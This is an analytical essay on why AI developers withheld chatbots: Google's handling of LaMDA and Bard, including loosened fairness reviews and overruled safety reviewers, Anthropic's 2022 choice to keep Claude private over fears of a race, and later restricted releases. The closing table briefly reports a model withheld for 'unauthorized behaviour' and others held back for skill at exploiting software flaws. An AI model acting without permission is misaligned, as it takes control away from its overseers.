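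Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, disputed the government's account of Bard's launch. She acknowledged that Bard had given a wrong answer in February but denied that Google had rushed the chatbot out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). Journalists who had followed the launch were unconvinced, and Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* accused Google of trying to rewrite history.

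### What the judge decided

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law by using its contracts to maintain a monopoly in search. He was "not persuaded" that the contracts had made Google less innovative. He found that search had changed a great deal in 15 years, largely because of Google, and that the evidence that Google had left innovative technologies "on the shelf" was "sparse". Citing an earlier case against Microsoft, he added that monopolists have reason to invest in research because innovation can strengthen their position and delay competitors. Gilbert and Newbery made a similar argument.

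He made "one notable exception", finding that Google had sped up Bard's launch, which he called a clear example of the company responding to competition. This finding contradicts Reid's account at least in part. But a company can hurry a product in response to a rival without having delayed it earlier to protect a monopoly.

Mehta therefore rejected the general claim about innovation and did not address the narrower question of why Google had withheld its chatbot. He had to decide how the contracts had affected competition, so the law did not require him to examine what Google's managers had been thinking in 2020. He also wrote that Google released LaMDA in 2021, although Google had only announced it. This error suggests that the decision to withhold LaMDA was not central to the case.

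For the same reason, the District Court's opinion is weaker evidence against cannibalization than the word "sparse" implies. Both sides finished gathering evidence in early 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch. For most of the previous two years, the government's lawyers had little reason to ask for documents about Meena or LaMDA. They also could not obtain some internal discussions, because Google had failed to preserve its employees' chat messages. The lawyers accused Google of destroying evidence and training staff to shield documents from investigators. Google replied that its policies were in good faith and had not harmed the government's case, and Mehta declined to punish it. A written admission about chatbots and advertising might therefore exist, or might once have existed, without reaching the court.

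### Cases the theory does not fit

Google's image generators are the clearest problem for the advertising theory. Imagen and Parti posed no obvious threat to search revenue, yet Google withheld them, as it did its music generator, MusicLM. Other motives were evidently enough to keep a model private, and they may also have applied to LaMDA, which had many of the same faults. OpenAI also withheld GPT-2, though it had no search business to protect.

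These cases show that the advertising theory is unnecessary, though it could still be true. Google could have withheld Imagen because of offensive pictures, and LaMDA because of both offensive answers and lost advertising. If lost advertising was a motive, LaMDA should have met more resistance inside Google than the image models did. Nobody has published a comparison, and one would be hard to make because LaMDA's creators spent years pressing for a launch, while the image models were new in 2022.

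Google also used language models where they improved search. Raghavan testified that Google had used Transformers since 2018 to interpret queries and documents. If someone searches for a vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets, the model identifies the vacuum cleaner, not the apartment or a pet, as what the person wants. Another model, MUM, helped rank results, and a Google engineer testified that it performed about as well as people on one set of measures.

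This refutes the claim that Google suppressed language models altogether, but it does little to distinguish between the possible motives. A company worried about cannibalization would use a model to rank web pages because doing so protects search revenue. A company worried about ordinary harms, its reputation or lawsuits would also use one, because a ranking model writes no text for users and so cannot defame anyone or make an embarrassing remark.

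Long before ChatGPT, Google answered some questions directly by placing short extracts from web pages and boxes of facts above its links. People who found what they needed there had less reason to click on anything. Google accepted this for years, which suggests that it did not object in principle to giving answers instead of links. However, most of these answers were probably to factual questions that carried few advertisements, while a chatbot could also advise people on what to buy.

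### Search revenue and the ruling of 2025

The same judge returned to AI in September 2025, when he decided what Google had to change. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for distribution. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* quoted him as saying that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He wrote that no witness at the 2023 trial had testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, whereas the first witness at the 2025 hearing emphasised that threat.

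Google's executives did not describe such a threat in 2023, even though a company accused of monopoly usually wants to show that it has dangerous competitors. This suggests that they still saw no near-term threat a year after ChatGPT's launch, in which case they are unlikely to have seen one in 2020. However, they may have kept quiet because admitting that chatbots endangered search would have helped the government argue that Google had a commercial motive for its earlier refusals.

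By 2025, internal documents shown at the later hearing had revealed Google's concern about rival AI apps taking some of its share of search, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 7% that day, although Google said its total searches were still growing.

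Mehta was more cautious about how far AI had already changed the market. He expected Google to have to spend billions to keep up in what he called a "GenAI arms race". But he acknowledged that AI Overviews, the summaries Google now places above its results, might have strengthened its position. According to MLex, he noted that they had increased American searches by 1.5% to 2%.

Google's revenue has so far shown no sign of the damage that the advertising theory predicts. Google opened AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024. Alphabet reported revenue from search and related services of $175 billion in 2023, $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025. This revenue grew by about 13% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 8% in 2023. Google executives told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much from advertising as other searches.

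The summaries reduced traffic to other websites. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, American adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. Some of this gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary. Still, it suggests that publishers bore much of the harm, as Google's executives had feared when they discussed AI answers and website owners.

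Revenue could have risen even if the summaries displaced some advertising. Mehta had found that Google could charge more for text advertisements than it could in a competitive market, so higher prices may have offset a loss of clicks. Google also controlled where advertisements appeared around its summaries, whereas a separate LaMDA chatbot would have had no space for them unless Google had designed it in. Above all, managers in 2020 had to act on their expectations because they could not have known that search would keep growing. If they did fear for their advertising, they were probably too pessimistic, judging by the later figures, but the fear could still have influenced their decision.

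## What changed after ChatGPT was released

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened Bard to the public about 16 weeks later. The period resembles a natural experiment because Google's competition changed suddenly while its chatbot still ran on LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021. If Google had withheld LaMDA for reasons unrelated to competitors, ChatGPT should have made little difference to that decision.

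The experiment is imperfect because other things were changing too. Google had begun letting small groups use LaMDA in August 2022, so it may already have been moving towards a wider release. Fox Business reported that Google also told the *Journal* it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2022), the company had just had its slowest growth since 2013, apart from one period during the pandemic. Even without ChatGPT, that slowdown would have given Google more reason to take a risk on a new product.

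### From the "code red" to Bard

At the December staff meeting, Jeff Dean cited reputational risk and also said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout. The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that a panel including Dean and Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to review the company's plans for AI products.

Grant and Metz had reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had changed the work of many groups, and staff from Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release AI products until the company's conference in May. Trust and Safety deals with abuse of Google's services. The transfers may have weakened independent oversight or given the product teams people who understood abuse.

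Pichai later denied having issued a code red. In a March interview, transcribed in PodiumVC's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), he said he had asked teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) still attributed the order to someone in management. Neither account disputes that Google's priorities had changed.

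Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, attended several meetings in December at Pichai's invitation. They approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. By January, Google planned to present more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot.

The January article drew on an internal slide presentation in which Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks. Each could lead to lawsuits or regulatory action, so the list is good evidence that executives were considering legal exposure by then. Google still released Bard two months later, which suggests that these risks were not decisive.

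The newspaper also reported that Google had created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Google would look for ways to let development teams conduct their own reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Pichai said in a March interview that the company was only removing bottlenecks and that its commitment to safety was unwavering. A faster review can still be thorough, but his answer does not explain why Google also needed to change its risk tolerance.

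Google announced Bard on 6 February. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that selected testers would use it first and the public would follow within weeks. When Google opened Bard on 21 March, it had already seen what could go wrong from its own mistake in the advertisement and Microsoft's trouble with Bing.

### What each motive predicts

Most of the proposed motives for withholding models would lead a lab to change course somewhat when a rival releases first, so Google's change does not prove that its earlier caution was insincere.

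| Motive | Likely response to a rival's release | Evidence that would favour this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Keep withholding a model that is dangerous in itself; release it if the only worry was starting a race | No launch, or a quiet launch of a weak model |
| Ordinary harms | Release once the product would do little harm beyond what the rival's already does | Repair of known faults before launch |
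| Reputational risk | Release, because the public now expects errors | Labels and warnings that lower expectations |
| Legal exposure | Little change, unless waiting becomes more costly | Removal of the content most likely to bring lawsuits |
| Cannibalization | Release, because search will lose users anyway | A chatbot kept apart from search and its advertisements |
| Unfinished or costly product | Release when it is ready, or earlier if the rival's success justifies the expense | Measured improvement, or a cheaper model |

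Under the release inequality described earlier, a rival's launch makes embarrassment less damaging and reduces the search revenue a company can protect by waiting. Once a race has begun, a company that worried about starting one can no longer prevent it by waiting, though it may still speed the race up by joining. Anthropic, which had no search business, also released its chatbot in March 2023.

Concern for users can lead to the same reversal, because a rival's release can reduce the harm that a company's own release would add. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million people would use a company's chatbot and that it would seriously mislead one in 10,000 of them. With no rival on the market, releasing it would harm 1,000 people. If 9 million of the 10 million would otherwise use a rival's equally faulty chatbot, the company's release would add harm only among the remaining million,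 or 100 people.

In symbols, let *N* be the number of people who would otherwise use no chatbot, *S* the number who would switch from the rival, *h* the company's rate of harm and *r* the rival's rate:

change in harm = *N* × *h* − *S* × (*r* − *h*)

If a company's chatbot is less harmful than a rival's, releasing it can reduce total harm. For example, if it is half as harmful, and its release harms 50 new users but spares 450 people who switch from the rival, total harm falls by 400. A company that cared about its users could therefore have refused to release a model in 2021 and released it in 2023 without changing its values.

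The reversal refutes only the idea that models had to meet a fixed safety standard before release, whatever competitors did. Google had often spoken as if it had such a rule, both in public about LaMDA and when its managers refused to release Meena.

It is uncertain whether Google could justify releasing Bard on the grounds that people would otherwise use a less safe chatbot. Some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors, as this argument requires. But Google could also reach many people who had never used a chatbot, and the more of them it reached, the less it could excuse Bard's faults by pointing to a rival's. In early December 2022, ChatGPT had about a million users, while billions used Google's search engine.

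### What staff said about safety review

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, rather than 99%.

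Google's managers had cited fairness when they refused a limited release of Meena. After ChatGPT's release, its head of AI governance suggested a lower standard for fairness so that products could launch sooner. This is the clearest sign that the threshold moved, though it is hard to know what a score of 80% meant in practice. Google kept at least one firm limit, its rule on child safety. But a failure there would have harmed children as well as Google's reputation and legal position, so we can't tell from the rule which of these concerned Google most.

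Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could seriously injure or kill someone. In February an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

In March, members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready for release because it might cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled them. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The accounts differ on how she treated the objection, but in both, Google launched Bard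 after its reviewers had raised it.

Bloomberg's sources may not have been typical, since employees who dislike a decision have more reason to talk to reporters. Gaurav Nemade, who had seen managers turn down Meena, told Bloomberg he saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red. Still, the complaints included documents and screenshots, and Gennai did not dispute in her reply that her team had objected.

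Two employees also said that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary in April 2023, except for certain sensitive subjects and some work for cloud customers. If that was also true earlier, a compulsory ethics review could not have kept LaMDA private, and executives must have had more choice than Google's references to its principles implied. However, Google's spokesman had told the *Journal* that many reviews had barred the chatbot from wider release.

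A former employee added that before the code red, Google's own engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models, and often tried out ideas on other companies' models. Bureaucracy, the cost of computing or fear of leaks would explain this better than fear of losing advertising, because engineers testing a model inside Google would not have taken users away from search. Access varied, though. Dean recalled employees having long conversations with Google's internal chatbots during the pandemic.

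### The safeguards that Google kept

Google released Bard with restrictions. Mello (2023) reported in *Google Invites Public To Test Drive Its AI Chatbot Bard* that users in the United States and Britain had to join a waiting list. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google had limited the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic. They warned that Bard could repeat stereotypes and state false information with confidence, and gave an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

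A waiting list and a limit on conversations protect both users and the company, because fewer people encounter a serious fault. These measures are some evidence of concern about ordinary harms, and they resemble the limited release that Google had refused the Meena team. Google accepted a limited release in 2023, which suggests that one had been possible all along.

The "experiment" label benefited Google more than its users. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive faults in products labeled this way. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* quoted Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, calling the label "a PR trick" that let large companies reach millions of people while avoiding accountability. Mitchell had left Google after a dispute, so she was not a neutral critic. The label can also make users more careful,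 but it does not correct bad advice on, for example, scuba diving. It is therefore better evidence of concern about Google's reputation than of concern about ordinary harms.

Google gave two explanations for putting a small version of LaMDA into Bard. In February Pichai wrote that the smaller model needed much less computing power and so could serve more users, who would provide more feedback. At the end of March he said he did not want to release a more capable model before Google could handle it well. The Decoder noted that smaller models were also cheaper to run, which mattered to a company that might have to answer hundreds of millions of queries a day.

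Running costs explain Google's choice of a smaller model for Bard at least as well as concern about safety does. A less capable model may be harder to misuse, but it can also make more mistakes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected a larger model, PaLM, to answer mathematical questions better, and he planned to put it into Bard within days. If Google used the smaller model out of caution, that caution delayed the larger one by only a few weeks.

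Google also kept Bard apart from search, putting the chatbot on its own web page with a "Google it" button below the answers. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the product's leader had told staff that Bard was "not search". Battelle Media (2023) quoted the *New York Times*'s view that Google was trying to adopt the technology while preserving one of the industry's most profitable businesses. A company worried that its chatbot would take business from its search engine would probably separate the two products and send users back to its advertisements.

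But the button also let people check Bard's answers, which a company worried about false information would want. In the post announcing Bard, Google said it would soon add AI-written answers to search, so it was not keeping the technology entirely away from its advertising. Bard's separation from search is therefore only weak evidence that Google feared cannibalizing its advertising business.

The January presentation is better evidence of Google's motives. Google prioritised correct facts, safety and removing misinformation for its planned search chatbot. It set a lower bar for other new products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without preventing it entirely. Google was thus most careful with the product on which its reputation and income depended. This favours the commercial motives, though an error in search would also mislead far more people than one in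 most other products.

These plans also included an app for creating and editing images. Google had withheld its image generators for reasons largely unrelated to search revenue. OpenAI's image generator had been open to everyone since September, so competition from a direct rival does not fully explain why Google prepared to release its own tools only after ChatGPT. The code red seems to have changed Google's attitude to risk across the company, and the threat to search only partly explains that change.

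The most useful test of Google's concern for users is whether it fixed Bard's known faults before the launch. According to Gennai's statement, Google trained the model further and strengthened its guardrails. But Google's reviewers still considered Bard unready in March, and the launch post warned of false answers and bias. This is stronger evidence than the speed of the launch that ordinary harms were not the main reason for Google's earlier refusals to release its models. Google may still have cared about these harms but expected few people to rely on Bard for anything dangerous.

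### Google's explanation

Google told the *Journal* that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products. It said it wanted to give Bard to testers, even if it was not perfect, because there was now a lot of excitement. Google was openly tying the decision to what the public wanted, since excitement about chatbots did not make LaMDA more accurate.

Pichai gave a more persuasive version in his March interview, saying that Google had perhaps paid more attention to where such models go wrong, while users also saw their potential. He did not think OpenAI had been reckless, and he found it reasonable to release the technology early so that society could adapt. On this account, nearly four months of public use of ChatGPT had given Google evidence about how people treated a chatbot that made mistakes. If Google had sincerely overestimated the harm, that evidence could have changed its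 mind.

When Kevin Roose asked how much safety had to do with Google not releasing Bard in 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was "tough to say" and talked about the work of turning a technology into a successful product. He could easily have given safety as the main reason, so his hesitation makes it more likely that Google had several reasons, including an unfinished product.

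The interviewers also asked Pichai about an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought its concerns deserved a hearing but saw no effective way to pause without involving governments, because other companies might continue. By this reasoning, restraint by one company is largely useless once others have gone ahead, so even an executive who sincerely feared catastrophe could keep competing.

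### The lower standard lasted

Google's response to mistakes in AI Overviews suggests that it did not restore the standards it had relaxed during the emergency that followed ChatGPT's release. Soon after their general release in 2024, these search summaries drew criticism for advising people to eat rocks and cook with glue. Goodwin reported in *Head of Google Search* that Elizabeth Reid, by then the head of search, told a company-wide meeting that Google should not "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". She wanted the company to take risks thoughtfully, test extensively and fix problems as it found them.

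Google said that some of the screenshots were fake and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. That figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong, because a summary can be false without breaking the policy. Google no longer treated occasional faults as a sufficient reason to withhold a product, even in search, where it had set its highest bar in January 2023. Reid's approach was close to the one OpenAI had defended since 2020, which was to release a model and learn from its use.

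The separation between chatbot and search did not last either. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) reported that Google was rebuilding its main search box to allow longer, chatbot-style conversations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, Google's current chatbot, and that Google was rapidly developing ways to use AI to earn more from advertising. Google may have combined the two products because it no longer feared for its search income once it could make money from both, or because its models had improved enough to ease fears about false answers.

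## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic decided in 2022 not to release Claude. Unlike Google when it kept LaMDA private, Anthropic had no search business to protect and no series of public controversies behind it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he feared that a release would set off a race between AI developers and leave too little time to make the systems safe. If that was the reason, this is the clearest case before 2023 of a company withholding a model because of catastrophic risk.

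Anthropic's founders had been through arguments about release before. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) reports that Amodei had led the teams at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, while his sister Daniela oversaw its policy and safety teams. They and several colleagues left because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial.

### What Anthropic had, and when

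*Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, dated the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 *Time* profile, Perrigo wrote that the company had just finished training the chatbot that summer, and that it was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. The two accounts can both be right, because developers usually keep training a chatbot after the first version works. Anthropic had about 50 employees when Amodei chose to keep testing Claude internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

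Anthropic began offering Claude on 14 March 2023, mainly through an interface for developers and through partners such as Notion and DuckDuckGo, according to *От спора о будущем ИИ до большого бизнеса*, a history on the Russian business site RB.RU. The company opened a chatbot website to the general public on 11 July, with a second version of the model.

### How the explanation developed

Anthropic first publicly explained this decision on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude. It wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it, and that it was now deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". It said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but did not mention a race in that passage. Elsewhere in the post, it warned that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy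 systems.

The remark about the gap is the most informative part because in it Anthropic pointed to what other developers had released. Those releases would matter only if the danger lay in being first. A company worried about bias or abuse would have pointed to improvements in Claude instead.

In July 2023 Roose, who had spent weeks inside the company, gave a different reason. He wrote that employees had feared how people might misuse the first Claude. Better safeguards could have eased that fear, but not the concern about a race between AI labs. Employees may have differed in their worries, or Roose may have shortened a longer explanation.

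When Amodei spoke to Perrigo in May 2024, he gave concern about an AI race as the main reason for withholding Claude. He said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimated that it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Amodei was more emphatic on a podcast in February 2026, after Anthropic had become a leading seller of AI to businesses. According to NDTV, he said the company had feared starting an arms race, and that waiting was "very commercially expensive" because it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had "gained a few months". Anthropic was still telling this story when it sold shares to the public that November. In *Anthropic*, an article about the company letting ChatGPT go first, Singh reported that the founders had told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again.

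Anthropic put more emphasis on the cost of withholding Claude as the years passed, since nobody could have known that cost in March 2023. It cited its concern about being first from the beginning, so it did not invent that concern after becoming successful, though it could have done so after seeing the effect of ChatGPT.

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

Each of these accounts came after ChatGPT had shown that one chatbot could start a race, so earlier evidence is more useful. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei argued at OpenAI, after GPT-2, for enlarging the company's language models as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. He therefore favoured building ahead of others and holding back the result about three years before he did it with Claude. The policy would also have helped OpenAI competitively by lengthening its lead.

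Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, spoke with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's launch. He came away believing that Anthropic planned to build models at or near the frontier for safety research, but to offer the public only second-best ones, to avoid adding to an arms race. If Branwen remembered correctly, Amodei was citing concern about a race before ChatGPT's launch could have prompted it. But Branwen published this recollection more than a year later, and it describes a general policy.

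Anthropic's research from 2022 fits its claim that it was using its chatbots to study safety. In August it published nearly 39,000 attempts by hired testers to make its models say harmful things. In December it described Constitutional AI, a method of training a chatbot to follow a written list of principles. But a company can study a model and sell it at the same time, so the research doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't also sell its models.

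### Money, staff and an unfinished product

Anthropic, then a company of 50 people, might have kept Claude private simply because it could not run a popular chatbot. OpenAI had been serving paying customers for two years when it launched ChatGPT. Anthropic would have had to build the service, find the computing power and deal with abuse with a staff it had hired mostly for research.

Hans (2022), in *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?*, reported that Anthropic had announced a $580 million funding round in late April, a few months before the decision. That would have paid for a good deal of computing. It also meant that Anthropic did not yet need income from customers, so waiting was easier than for a start-up about to run out of cash.

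Limited capacity better explains why Anthropic did not launch Claude widely than why it did not launch it at all. Anthropic could have opened Claude to a few thousand people on a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Concern about an AI race explains why Anthropic would refuse even that, because a few thousand users would have been enough to show competitors what Claude could do.

Amodei said that Anthropic was free to release its model once the arms race had begun. Yet after ChatGPT's launch, the company took 15 weeks to offer Claude to businesses and more than seven months to open it to everyone. If only readiness was holding Claude back by then, Anthropic could hardly have launched a full product in the summer of 2022.

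Anthropic had other worries by 2023. Roose found employees asking, before the public launch, whether a surge of users would overload the servers, and whether Claude might threaten someone and cause a public relations problem like Bing's. Testers kept finding new ways the second version could be dangerous. Concerns about reputation and ordinary harms were therefore slowing Anthropic down then, and may have done so earlier.

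The timing of the release does not clearly distinguish safety from commercial motives either. RB.RU attributed about $500 million of the 2022 funding to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and investors around him. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had already received the money, but it could no longer expect more from its richest backer, and ChatGPT was showing investors that people wanted chatbots. Anthropic therefore had new commercial reasons to release Claude just as its reason for waiting disappeared.

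### What the story was worth

Anthropic has benefited from its reputation for caution. Roose judged that its focus on safety had helped its image and given its executives more influence with regulators and lawmakers. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that wanted a model that would not behave unpredictably or make up facts. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei was still defending Anthropic in October 2026 by pointing to another model it had held back.

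In 2022 the audience for such a reputation was smaller, but it included investors and employees Anthropic depended on. Several early investors, including Bankman-Fried, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Many early employees came from the movement too. A hurried launch could have upset these people. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the *Core views* post, Matuschak complained that the post omitted the incentives of founders, funders and staff, which he expected to push strongly towards acceleration. In 2022, however, some of those incentives weighed against releasing Claude.

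Anthropic's first public account of the decision, however, took up two sentences in the middle of a long post, more than six months later. If the company had withheld Claude for the sake of its image, it would have wanted people to know. It seems more likely that it made the decision for other reasons and later found the story useful.

The size of the sacrifice is also easy to overstate. Amodei expected a release to bring money and attention, but nobody knew in August 2022 that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history. If he had seen, to use invented figures, a 5% chance of a success worth $20 billion, the expected loss from waiting would have been $1 billion, which is large but far less than it looks in hindsight. Perrigo noted that many people in AI safety nonetheless took the decision as a signal that Anthropic put safety before money.

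Fear of a race was probably a real reason for the decision. It fits what Amodei is said to have argued in 2019 and October 2022, and it explains Anthropic's remark about the gap better than the alternatives do. Its effect is less certain. An unfinished product and a tiny staff might have kept Claude from the general public until 2023 anyway. If so, the fear of a race prevented only an early trial or a sale to a few customers.

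### Whether word of Claude hastened ChatGPT

For several years, people in AI safety circles repeated a rumour that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT because it had heard about Claude. One of them, writing after Anthropic's first account, estimated a roughly 30% chance that a version of the rumour was true.

Reuters published better evidence in June 2026, in a report carried by Inside Retail. Four people familiar with the matter said that when OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. Some OpenAI employees were already working on an assistant, and John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately building a chat interface. The company had considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. After the rumours arrived in mid-November, one of the four said, "it was like,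 we got to ship this in two weeks".

The four sources are anonymous, and Schulman did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI has not confirmed the story, so it is well sourced but not established. However, it gives specific dates and is unflattering to OpenAI, which would have rushed out a product because of gossip about a competitor. If the story is true, Anthropic's decision has to be judged against more than one alternative.

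| What Anthropic might have done in 2022 | When the first such chatbot would have reached the public | Difference from 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Claude to the public immediately | Late August 2022 | Three months earlier |
| Begin preparing a launch in late August, and take 15 weeks | 30 November 2022, since ChatGPT would still have come first | None |
| Build no chatbot, or keep it completely secret | March 2023, if OpenAI had kept to the date it was considering | Three and a half months later |

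Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months depends on the first comparison. The restraint achieved nothing under the second. Under the third, Anthropic brought the race forward by building Claude at all, and withholding it only partly made up for that. The dates are rough. OpenAI's two weeks show how fast a lab can release a chatbot when it hurries, though OpenAI already had customers and the computers to serve them. OpenAI might also have launched later than March 2023, or another company might have launched first.

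Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Roose that developers who believe language models could threaten humanity's existence should stop building more advanced ones. The third comparison gives some support to his objection. Amodei replied that researchers have to build powerful models to study their dangers, and that if Anthropic never released anything, people would be using less safe products. His second point did not apply in the summer of 2022, when hardly anyone was using a chatbot of this kind, and it became a reason to release Claude only once ChatGPT had users.

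Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose that two labs each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release, while a lab that releases alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does, but if both release, both end up worse off than if they had waited.

In 2022, according to Reuters, OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but apparently not that Anthropic had decided to keep it private. From outside, a lab that is testing a chatbot and holding it back looks much like one that is about to launch, so Anthropic's restraint could not reassure a competitor that did not know about it. Announcing the decision might have helped, but it would also have revealed to every other developer that such a chatbot was possible.

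The decision did not prevent a race and at best delayed one, as was foreseeable. If there had been a 25% chance each month that some other company would launch a similar product, Anthropic could have expected to gain about four months by waiting. Amodei has said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, so he had no reason to expect a long delay. Someone sincerely concerned about safety could still have thought a few months worthwhile. But the delay had a drawback even by Amodei's own standards because, as Perrigo wrote, ChatGPT made regulators notice the risks he had been worrying about for years.

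### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

The 2022 decision became part of a larger dispute in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Some early supporters thought the company had promised never to release such a model.

Moskovitz was one of them. He believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, and Branwen said his own conversation with Amodei had left him with the same impression. A critic of the company has reported that a former FTX executive also believed this. The first two versions of Claude were weaker than GPT-4, which fits such a policy. In *Core views*, Anthropic had written that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies.

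Employees replied that this had never been a commitment. One researcher who joined in 2023 said staff had certainly talked about thinking carefully before releases, but he had always taken this as general thinking about strategy. Another person answered that an Anthropic employee had described the promise as widespread in 2022. The researcher had seen that employee's words and did not read them that way.

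The published text favours the employees on whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind competitors. In March 2023 Anthropic called its approach a "balancing act" and said only that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It also warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers with systems far behind the best ones. It planned to make commitments in the near future that outsiders could check, but these concerned safety standards for more powerful models, not staying behind competitors.

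But a public document cannot show what Amodei said in private. Moskovitz was an investor with a strong interest in the answer, and he and Branwen probably would not both have misunderstood in the same way unless Amodei had said something to encourage it. Amodei may have described his plans at the time and later changed them, or he may have been vague in a way that reassured potential supporters. Anthropic's plans had grown by the spring of 2023. According to Roose, a leaked fundraising document suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

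If the critics are right that Amodei told supporters before ChatGPT that Anthropic would let others go first, his later explanation for withholding Claude is more credible, because he had given it before he had anything to explain. The policy would also have lasted less than two years after he described it to Branwen.

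## Later decisions to withhold or restrict models

Anthropic already had a written policy on dangerous models when its supporters argued over Claude 3 in 2024. Published policies of this kind, called frontier safety frameworks, tie tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and other leading companies followed. The companies promised that if they found a model too risky, they would not release it until it had adequate protections. In principle this should make their motives easier to identify, because outsiders can compare a decision to withhold a model with a rule the company wrote beforehand.

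Some later decisions resembled the earlier ones. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and offered it only to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation in an election year. The main decisions of 2026 concerned models that could break into computers or act without permission.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | What the developer kept back | Reason given |
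|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | The model, from all but selected partners | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | Its most advanced hacking functions, from all but a small group of testers | It met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | September | The model, from the public | Unauthorized behaviour |
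| A Muse model | Meta | Disclosed in September | The model, for a time | Safety and security |
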